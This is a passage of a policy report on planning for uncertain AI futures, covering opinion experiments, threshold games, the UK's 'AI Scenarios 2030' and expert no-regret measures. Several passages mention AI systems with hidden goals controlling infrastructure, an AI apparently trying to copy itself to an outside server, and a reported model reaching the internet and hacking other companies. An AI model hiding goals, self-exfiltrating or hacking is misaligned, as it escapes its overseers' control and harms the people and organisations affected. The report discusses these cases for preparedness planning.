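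Something similar may happen with AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its present harms or benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that worry stayed higher than worry about catastrophe.

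These results suggest that a vivid account of take-off could weaken middle-case planning by making an extreme future easier to take seriously. But the added belief would come from the quality of the writing, not evidence. If an official body describes take-off in ten vivid pages and a plateau in one dull paragraph, it unintentionally gives take-off more weight. Giving every scenario the same length and detail would reduce that problem, but people can still overrate all the scenarios at once, as Tetlock's experts did.

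### What AI timelines and uncertainty do to public opinion

In a survey experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly told some of 2,440 US adults that job losses from "transformative AI" would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no timeline. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses than the later ones did, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Any of the three dates made people somewhat more concerned than the control group but did not change their policy preferences.

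UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the messages also did little to change when respondents expected the job losses. The experiment therefore shows that a short message is a weak way to change expectations. It doesn't show that people don't care when AI arrives, since someone who really came to believe in a date of 2027 might want very different policies.

Battiston and colleagues tested a message closer to presenting a range. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people, some of whom read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described possible gains and losses, and promised policies to promote the technology and protect workers. Other respondents read an optimistic version, a pessimistic one, or no statement.

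| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced, "uncertain future" | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant effect |

The changes are relative to people who read no statement, of whom 64% wanted government intervention and 45% were willing to sign. After reading that the future was uncertain, more people wanted intervention but fewer were willing to sign, which looks like a mild form of paralysis. The fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people without a clear prior view of the technology.

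Uncertainty may not have caused the drop in signing, though. The optimistic statement reduced signing by nearly as much. The politician in the balanced statement also promised to deal with both sides of the problem, which might have convinced readers that a petition was unnecessary. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. A government that wants lasting support for preparing for several AI futures would probably need to repeat the message many times.

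McDowell and Kause's medical experiment is more reassuring about ranges. People who saw a range for a medicine's benefit were about as willing to take it as people who saw a single figure, and they trusted the information about as much. People told only that there was too little evidence for an estimate trusted the information less, but still guessed that the medicine would improve outcomes by 30–50% compared with a placebo. Schneider had warned that users of climate scenarios would similarly make up their own figures if they weren't given any.

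### Policymakers and unknown odds

Officials may dislike unknown odds in themselves, a tendency psychologists call ambiguity aversion. The usual test uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Players win a prize if they draw the colour they bet on. Most people prefer the urn with the known mixture whichever colour they bet on, although they have no reason to think the other urn gives them a worse chance.

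For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti ran an experiment with urns like these at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They collected answers from 80 policymakers and later from 189 university students, according to the outline *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022). The policymakers were generally ambiguity averse. The experiment also tested compound risk, in which a lottery with known odds decides what is in the urn, so a careful player can work out the overall chance. A player who disliked only compound risk might just be bad at the arithmetic. Policymakers with more quantitative training differed from those with less in how they handled compound risk, but not in their attitude to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti conclude that the policymakers' aversion to ambiguity need not be a mistake and may be a genuine preference for known odds,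 although Todesco calls it irrational in *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, an article from Bosetti's university.

Whether this preference leads to paralysis depends on which choice an official sees as ambiguous. A minister who sees the present situation as known and a new AI agency as a gamble will tend to wait, but one who thinks waiting exposes the country to a disaster of unknown likelihood will tend to pay for protection. The rule for imprecise probabilities described earlier, which is a formal version of ambiguity aversion, ranked waiting last. The urn experiment therefore shows that officials care about missing odds, but not that they would fail to act.

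### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

The clearest failures in these experiments occur in groups. In an experiment that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, groups of ten students decided how much money to contribute to avoiding a shared catastrophe. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost money. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew where it was, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference. Players who didn't know the threshold could suggest a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but they pledged too little and then contributed less than they had pledged.

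An invented example shows why the threshold's location matters. Suppose ten players have €20 each, plus €18 each in a separate account that they lose if the group's contributions fall below a threshold. If the threshold is €100, each player can give €10 to save €18. Once the other nine have given €10 each, the last player gains €8 by giving too.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150, each euro that raises total contributions within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.80 to the group but only 18 cents to the player who gives the euro, so each player does better by keeping the money. If everyone keeps it, they all lose their accounts and finish with €20 each, instead of the €23 each would have had if everyone had given €15.

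Narrowing the range can restore cooperation. If the threshold is between €92 and €108, each euro within the range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.25 percentage points, which is worth about €1.13 to the giver. A player therefore gains by giving, provided they trust the others to bring the total into the range. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested thresholds with different amounts of uncertainty and found a similar pattern. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when uncertainty was small, and almost always failed when it was large.

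Publishing probabilities would not have helped these groups, because the players already knew the odds. They failed because each player could benefit from the others' contributions, and a wide range made it more tempting to rely on them. Leaving out the odds does seem to make things worse. In *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold, did worse when they knew only its odds, and did worst when the threshold was ambiguous, meaning that they didn't know the odds either. Early, credible commitments helped groups cope.

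Warning signs help only if they are precise. In the game described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a signal that located the threshold to within 10% improved cooperation, though not reliably, and one that located it to within 30% did not help. According to the paper, an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all, so telling players about a danger they can't locate is better than leaving it out.

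Governments are also unsure when they will have to be ready for AI. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game in which groups didn't know how many rounds they had left to reach the target. Some players gave generously early, but contributions became more unequal, and high uncertainty about timing seemed to reduce success. In the groups that succeeded, players strongly reciprocated what others had given.

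These games are evidence of a kind of paralysis that a better-informed official could not overcome alone. A single government building its own emergency capacity doesn't face this problem, because it keeps most of the benefit. Governments negotiating a shared limit on AI development would face it, and nobody can currently say to within 10% at what level of capability an AI system would escape control. Unlike the students, though, governments can sign treaties, inspect one another and punish cheating. They may also disagree about whether a threshold exists, which the games don't allow.

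### How far students and online panels stand in for officials

Most of these participants were students or members of online panels. They may be adequate substitutes for policymakers in studies of basic attitudes. Berger and Bosetti's main results from policymakers also held for their students, and the forecasters who overrated the scenario of an invasion of Poland were professionals. Students seem to be a worse guide to how policymakers judge new evidence.

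*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports the best direct comparison. The participants were 217 policymakers at the Paris conference and 140 European MBA students. More than half of the policymakers were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations. Everyone first estimated the chances that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C. They then saw the range of climate model forecasts for a particular emissions path and estimated the chances for that path.

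The two groups started with similar beliefs but responded differently to the models' forecasts. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, compared with 25% of the students. Another 61% of the policymakers moved towards the forecasts, and 18% did not move. On average, the policymakers' new estimates stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts, and negotiators moved less than the other policymakers. Policymakers had more confidence in their initial views than the students did. Bosetti and colleagues also suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position.

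This indirectly supports the worry about middle-case planning. An official who already expects AI to keep advancing at its recent pace will probably expect much the same after reading a range, and publishing odds might change that less than experiments on students suggest. The estimates also show that many people are uncomfortable with probabilities. Only 18% of respondents gave four initial estimates that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

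The format made a difference to the policymakers but not to the students. Some participants saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the model forecasts, while others also saw a dot for each model. With the dots, policymakers' estimates were closer to the forecasts for every outcome except warming above 4°C. An official AI report could print each forecaster's estimate next to the range without endorsing any of them. Readers would then see how many forecasters expect take-off soon. The exception for warming above 4°C is a reason for caution, though, because an AI report would most need to convey extreme outcomes.

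Even the Paris participants answered alone and had nothing at stake. A real AI policy passes through advisers, budget officials and ministers, who may correct one another's errors or may settle on whatever nobody objects to. Nobody seems to have given officials an unweighted range of AI scenarios and measured what they did with it. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by giving some officials the three scenarios alone and others the same scenarios with forecasters' odds, then asking each official to divide a fixed budget between measures for each scenario, with the option of keeping money for later. They could measure paralysis by the money kept back and middle-case planning by the share spent on the continuing-progress scenario.

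## Government AI scenarios and what departments did with them

The UK has the best public record of how officials use a range of AI scenarios that have no probabilities attached. On 15 June 2026, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. GO-Science wants every department to use these scenarios for planning, and 13 departments and agencies contributed to its workshops. The Department for Work and Pensions, which would pay benefits to people who lost their jobs to AI, is not listed among them.

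### How GO-Science built the scenarios

GO-Science devised the method in 2023, while preparing for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI and hard to predict. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. It compared every outcome with every other and removed the incoherent or implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

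The vote removed eight futures that had passed the coherence test, so a plan that works in all five scenarios could still fail in a future GO-Science had found plausible. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on this first set, also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

For 2026, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, since companies can use AI widely without dismissing many people. That made six uncertainties: capability, distribution (how many companies and countries have the best models, and who can use them), security (whether AI stays under control and how much criminals can do with it), adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty.

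| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

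The scores are relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than in mid-2026. They are also approximate. For example, the main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution, while an annex gives it a 2.

In both slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, companies give AI little autonomy, and the economy barely benefits. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals and rogue AI systems do serious damage.

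If progress continues, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace staff on a large scale, only half of those replaced find new work, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and it controls critical infrastructure.

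The only take-off scenario also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a department's plan fails in that scenario, the department can't easily tell whether the cause was fast progress, uncontrolled AI or an arms race. Two of the five scenarios are slow, two are continuing and one is take-off, so a reader who treats them as equally likely gives take-off a probability of one in five. The invented example of hidden weights in the discussion of decision theory had the same structure.

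The update raised the low end of the capability range. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, investors give up on AI and look for the next big development. GO-Science replaced it with Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint. It also merged two dangerous scenarios into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

GO-Science's scenarios leave out any new UK government policy so that departments can test their own ideas against them. Augmented Growth doesn't quite follow this rule, because in it the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed on international safety standards. Departments therefore shouldn't read it as a description of what happens if the UK adopts no new policy.

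### How likelihoods return in the findings

GO-Science says that estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the scope of its work. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Its key findings nevertheless include several forecasts, one of which is that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay highly concentrated until 2030. This implies that the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is relatively unlikely.

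Another finding is that adoption is rapid and extensive "in most futures". This is weak evidence about the real future, because experts chose the original five scenarios for their variety and GO-Science then revised them by hand. If the experts had voted for two more scenarios with low adoption, the finding might have been the opposite. Readers can piece together a GO-Science forecast from remarks like these, but it has no numbers to check later.

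### Three ways to use the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the AI future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it, separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence. In stress testing, they test an existing or proposed policy against all five scenarios to see where it fails and who gains or loses. In the third, they add a shock, such as a safety check that stops working because nobody can test a very general AI system in all its uses.

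Suppose a ministry is stress-testing a scheme that retrains accountants who lose their jobs to AI. In the Slow Burn scenario, accountancy is among the worst-hit occupations, but most of the losses are in junior roles, so a small scheme would be enough. In Augmented Growth, many new jobs appear and the scheme works well. In Transformation Economy, far more people need retraining while tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises, so the scheme is likely to run short of money when demand is highest. The remaining jobs mostly involve manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so retraining accountants for other office work would probably fail too. The ministry could agree now to increase funding as unemployment rises, and include courses in care work and skilled trades.

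The ministry can run this test without probabilities, but it would need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on the scheme before any scenario arrives. GO-Science also asks departments to work out what they would have to measure to know which scenario is approaching. If each department does this alone, they may track different indicators and disagree about which scenario the country is in.

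### How the health department narrowed the range

GO-Science says departments across government have used the scenarios, but it describes only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own study, and its officials supplied the account of that work. They assumed high AI capability because they thought the question for health and social care was how the UK would use and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

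They then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for their field. Adoption, for example, came to include whether using AI would build British capability or tie the health system to a supplier's platform, and global cooperation came to include whether the UK should build its AI or buy it.

The officials dropped the two slow scenarios and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They extended these further into the future to test the health system under more extreme conditions, and assessed each one under the same headings, including patient experience, the workforce and equity. They refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

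The department kept the most extreme scenario, so this was not middle-case planning. But the scenarios had come without likelihoods, and by leaving out the slow trajectory, the department in effect gave it a probability of zero, at least for this study. The events of late 2026 suggest that this was a reasonable bet about capability.

But when the department dropped the slow scenarios, it also lost the low-adoption future in Slow Burn. It had kept adoption as an uncertainty, yet the three remaining scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption. This matters in health care, where good technology can go unused. In Slow Burn, legal liability limits how much companies use AI, and public opposition deters some uses in health care. GO-Science itself warns that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption.

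Suppose the health service trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans. If the courts then hold doctors personally liable for the AI's mistakes, hospitals may hardly use it, leaving patients to wait longer. None of the three scenarios would reveal this weakness unless officials also varied adoption within them, which the published account does not mention. The department could have covered this risk without changing its assumption about capability by adding a scenario that scored 3 for capability and 1 for adoption.

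The narrower range could also influence what officials want to spend money on. In the field experiments on infrastructure planning described earlier, experts came to favour investments that were useful in the scenario they had just worked through. Health officials who have worked only with high-adoption scenarios may come to favour spending on technology over spending on staff.

The account ends with the refined scenarios and includes no policy or budget that changed as a result. The department could still analyse its options with an unweighted range of scenarios, but the account doesn't show whether the range helped it make any decisions or improve health policy.

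### Other governments' scenarios

Official scenario sets differ in what they count as slow progress. The OECD's February 2026 set has four trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK set has no stall scenario, since AI improves considerably by 2030 even in Slow Burn. A government that says it has prepared for the slow case could therefore mean AI that stops improving or AI that writes nearly all software. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published five scenarios for Europe that range from a plateau to a take-off.

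Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran a scenario exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Officials therefore took part from the start, whereas most British departments have to adapt scenarios that another office wrote.

The United States has cut back general foresight while adding a committee for AI. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence closed the Strategic Futures Group, which had published *Global Trends*, a report on the long-term future, every four years. Congress then required the Department of Defense, through the defence act for 2026, to set up a committee on AI futures with a remit that includes AGI. The committee can help the armed forces prepare, but it would probably be of little use to a labour or education department.

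### The risk register

Britain also has an emergency planning system that depends on likelihoods. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2%, and the highest means a chance above 25%. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and of deliberate attacks over the next two, because such threats change faster.

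Planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For instance, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score.

Under older rules, a risk had to be a credible possibility within two years, according to a description of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). There also had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year or, for attacks, evidence that somebody had both the intent and the capability. Mengesha and colleagues, who rated government capabilities in AI crises in a pilot study, argue that the two-year horizon and the minimum likelihood exclude the kind of novel risk that advanced AI poses. The 2026 guide's five-year horizon for non-malicious risks weakens this criticism because it reaches past 2030.

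The minimum likelihood would probably not exclude AI either. In the forecasts quoted at the start of this report, the chance of very rapid AI progress within a few years ranges from 8% to more than 50%. If such progress had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a national emergency, a deliberately low assumption, the overall chance would still be 8 in 100,000 under the 8% forecast. Spread over five years, that is 1.6 in 100,000 a year, which is above the old minimum.

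Wide bands also make the forecasters' disagreement matter less. If rapid progress had, to invent a figure, a 1 in 20 chance of causing an emergency, the forecast of 8% would give an overall likelihood of 0.4% and a forecast of 50% would give 2.5%. Those results fall in neighbouring bands, 0.2–1% and 1–5%. A real figure in place of the 1 in 20 would be hard to defend, but a register needs only a rough answer, and people who disagree about the exact probability may still be able to settle on a band.

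A bigger obstacle is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government assesses its 26 chronic risks separately, in the *Chronic risks analysis*. Officials responsible for an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, have to show how AI could make it worse. That works for familiar emergencies that AI makes more frequent or severe, but an AI system that escapes human control may not fit any existing entry. GO-Science, meanwhile, asks departments to prepare for sudden change. In its Take-Off scenario, large and sudden changes in employment begin in 2029, and the leading system controls critical infrastructure while hiding its goals.

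The register's history also shows the danger of preparing for only one version of a risk. Pandemic influenza topped the list from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not account for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, says planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the whole method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027. The likelihood-based system is becoming a little more like scenario planning as a result.

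### Checking what government can do

The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal check of how well prepared the government is to respond to the worst cases in its planning assumptions. It covers 23 response capabilities. In 2026, for the first time, the Cabinet Office set up a dedicated team to challenge the assessment's conclusions, with support from GO-Science.

Mengesha and colleagues object that *AI Scenarios 2030* explores possible worlds without saying what a government would need to be able to do in them. An assessment of the government's capabilities would come closer than the scenarios to showing a minister what to fix. Take-Off, for example, includes a leaked memo suggesting that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. A capability assessment would establish who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, and whether that agency could legally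 order a data centre to shut it down. Officials can work this out today without estimating when such an escape might happen.

Mengesha and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two approaches by matching their invented crises with GO-Science's five scenarios. Every crisis fitted at least two scenarios. If that result holds, a department can't dismiss a capability just because it doubts one scenario. But the researchers did the matching themselves, and their set is weighted towards severe crises.

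The capabilities assessment tests the government against the worst cases in its planning assumptions, so it will test the response to an AI emergency only if those assumptions include one. GO-Science wrote the AI scenarios and helped to challenge the assessment, so it is well placed to connect the two. Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

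The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, called current resilience plans largely out of date, because they deal with one emergency at a time and neglect crises that happen together or set each other off. It also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks, most of them unconnected. Planning for one emergency at a time is a serious weakness for AI policy, since the Take-Off scenario combines mass unemployment, an international arms race and loss of control over critical systems. A department that tests its plan against each of these separately would miss that the staff and money it needs for one may already be committed to another.

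### When events overtake a range

Part of the UK's slow trajectory was out of date within six months. It describes AI in 2030 as still "limited at producing novel insights", but by December 2026 AI had solved major open problems in mathematics. Progress in the slow scenarios only slows after 2028, so GO-Science expected this limit to last through at least two more years of rapid progress and then a slowdown.

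The slow trajectory allows AI to outperform experts in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer. GO-Science's glossary includes parts of mathematics in these domains, so GO-Science could reply that mathematics is a special case. But the slow trajectory's own examples are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics is added only in the continuing trajectory. Even when a computer can check whether a proof is valid, a person or an AI system still needs insight to come up with it.

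Most of the slow trajectory could still prove right. AI might remain worse than skilled people at negotiating, setting strategy and building relationships, and might still need someone to step in occasionally. Companies and hospitals might adopt it slowly. A ministry of justice could keep using Slow Burn with little change, but a research council deciding how to train mathematicians would need a substantially different scenario.

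The "continuing trajectory" scenario may also be slower than its name suggests. GO-Science cites METR measurements showing that the longest software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere, *AI Scenarios 2030* gives an older estimate of a doubling every seven months.

In the continuing trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach that level in spring 2028. At one every three months, it would do so in early 2027. GO-Science warns that the measurements cover well-defined software tasks and don't show the same ability in messier work. Comparing just two dates can also exaggerate the pace. Still,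 for software at least, the "continuing" scenario may assume that progress slows down.

GO-Science tried to prevent this kind of ageing by describing broad outcomes in 2030 instead of tracking individual models. It also revises its scenarios quickly by the standards of climate research. But the first set, which included a warning that parts might soon become dated, was dated January 2024, published in April 2025 and replaced in June 2026. At AI's 2026 pace of progress, a 15-month delay in publication could make the slow end of a range obsolete before most officials had seen it.

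A fixed annual revision would be better than this, but it would not have included the mathematics results for another six months. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying revisions to events. For example, they suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind later-dated scenarios once AI can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so on METR's measure AI would reach that point between late 2026 and autumn 2027, depending on which doubling time is right. Either way, GO-Science would have to revise its scenarios well before 2030.

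Revising all the scenarios whenever a new model comes out would leave departments too little time to turn them into plans. The health department's version, for example, took a round of interviews. If each department worked from a different edition, the scenarios would no longer be a shared starting point. But scenarios that are never revised can become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a fixed set of US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

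As a compromise, GO-Science could update the parts of *AI Scenarios 2030* at different rates. The three capability trajectories are in a short annex, which GO-Science says departments can use without the longer stories. GO-Science could check that annex every three months, correct any capability limit that AI has already passed, and tell departments which of their plans might depend on that limit. It could rewrite the full scenarios once a year, or sooner if a trigger like Sarma and colleagues' is met. The Cabinet Office already updates the National Security Risk Assessment on a rolling basis, so British officials are used to working with a document that changes.

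## Expert lists of measures that pay off in every scenario

Since 2025, several groups of American experts have published lists of "no-regret" or "low-regret" measures, which a department could start on without waiting for an updated set of scenarios. The lists largely agree on how a government should find out what AI can do, but agree much less on how it should respond.

### What the lists have in common

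In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. Participants repeatedly called for "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out six policy options based on that meeting. Sarma and colleagues include a similar list in their forecasting review for RAND.

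The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists measures meant to make society more resilient, which they think would help however AI develops. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three contributors to *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario. The longest list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in August 2026. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out how the US could prepare for AI that automates AI research.

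| Measure | Sarma and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Narayanan and Kapoor | Joint statement | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking AI progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent testing of AI models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
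| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against AI-enabled attacks | No | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Support for a free press and fair labour markets | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tighter chip export controls | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Incident reporting shows why such measures appeal to people with opposite expectations about AI progress. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), reports can help companies avoid repeating a failure, reveal new risks, show whether safeguards work and help insurers set prices. These uses matter even if AI barely improves. But reporting laws may not cover the incidents that matter most in a take-off. Fist and colleagues describe a recent case in which an unreleased OpenAI model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. They say neither California's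 law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

Agreement between the five lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts talk to one another. RAND staff attended the meeting in the Capitol, and Sarma and colleagues thank Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for comments on their draft. The joint statement is more persuasive than the other lists because its authors disagree about much else.

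The joint statement's five authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Results in 2026 have already overtaken that forecast, at least for mathematics. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can was then 2030, and he now expects such AI sooner. The shared policy proposals look no less sensible despite these changes.

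### Where the lists differ

Some measures are on only one list because they depend on a particular view of AI. Few lists make this dependence as clear as Narayanan and Kapoor's, which adds a fourth group of measures to the three they call no-regret. The fourth group includes promoting competition, releasing models that anyone can download, and spreading regulation among several agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing them cautiously, while preparing to change course.

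Fist and colleagues say each of their recommendations should have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment do not easily meet that condition. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that tighter controls could raise that ratio to well over a hundred. Together with other measures, the controls might extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years, which could give the US time to manage the risks in a take-off.

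The obvious cost of the controls is lost sales. Fist and colleagues argue that while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American buyer. That would stop being true if demand for AI slumped, which is quite likely if AI progresses slowly. Chipmakers would then lose sales, and the lead that the controls protect would matter less.

Other experts also disagree about how useful such controls would be if AI advances quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest step on which reasonable people can differ. But they say the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones.

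*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the US try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or to restrict progress towards it. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If Frelinger and Mueller are right that an all-out race is itself a serious danger, extending the American lead could be worse than leaving it unchanged, for instance if it made China more desperate to catch up.

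Measures that everyone supports can also lead to disagreement later. Suppose government testers find that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders and access to dangerous materials. Fist and colleagues would do that too, but they also want the government to agree on thresholds beyond which it would encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest research. A government that funds testing will still have to choose between these responses. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six possible national strategies for the US and likewise offers no-regret steps only as first foundations for a comprehensive one.

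Even the agreed measures have made slow progress. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, all of which both sides support. They blame the way American government works. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company, but resilience requires legislation and money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. By August there were federal bills on incident reporting and whistleblowers, but Fist and colleagues were still urging Congress to legislate. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios would not have helped much, because people who disagree about the odds already supported these measures.

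### Which policies depend on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on one. The first group is mostly institutional and includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. These would still be useful if AGI came in 2030, in 2050, or through a completely different technology. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which depend on AGI being close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which depends on it being further off. A government that adopts a policy from the second group should state which timeline it assumes and decide how it will reconsider the policy.

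Sarma and colleagues then match three areas of policy to different kinds of evidence:

| Policy area | Evidence that should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Innovation and competitiveness | None, support should be continuous | Research, training and computing infrastructure take years to pay off |
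| Jobs, education and training | Observed job losses, wage changes and productivity | Governments can measure these and adjust their response |

A security agency and a labour ministry can respond at different speeds to the same AI system, which makes it easier to act while forecasters disagree. If security policy responds to capabilities, the government has to test models before companies release them. To do that, it needs access to the models and needs staff who can assess them.

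Sarma and colleagues want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing programme too early. They also warn that a capability shown in a test may be less dangerous in practice, because someone with a pathogen design still has to obtain materials and make the design work.

The least convincing claim is that governments can set innovation policy without considering timelines. That is probably true of research grants for medical AI. But a government that funds more computing power may bring a take-off closer, and if progress stalls, it may have paid for data centres that nobody needs. Support for AI research is sensible in many scenarios, but its risks differ between them.

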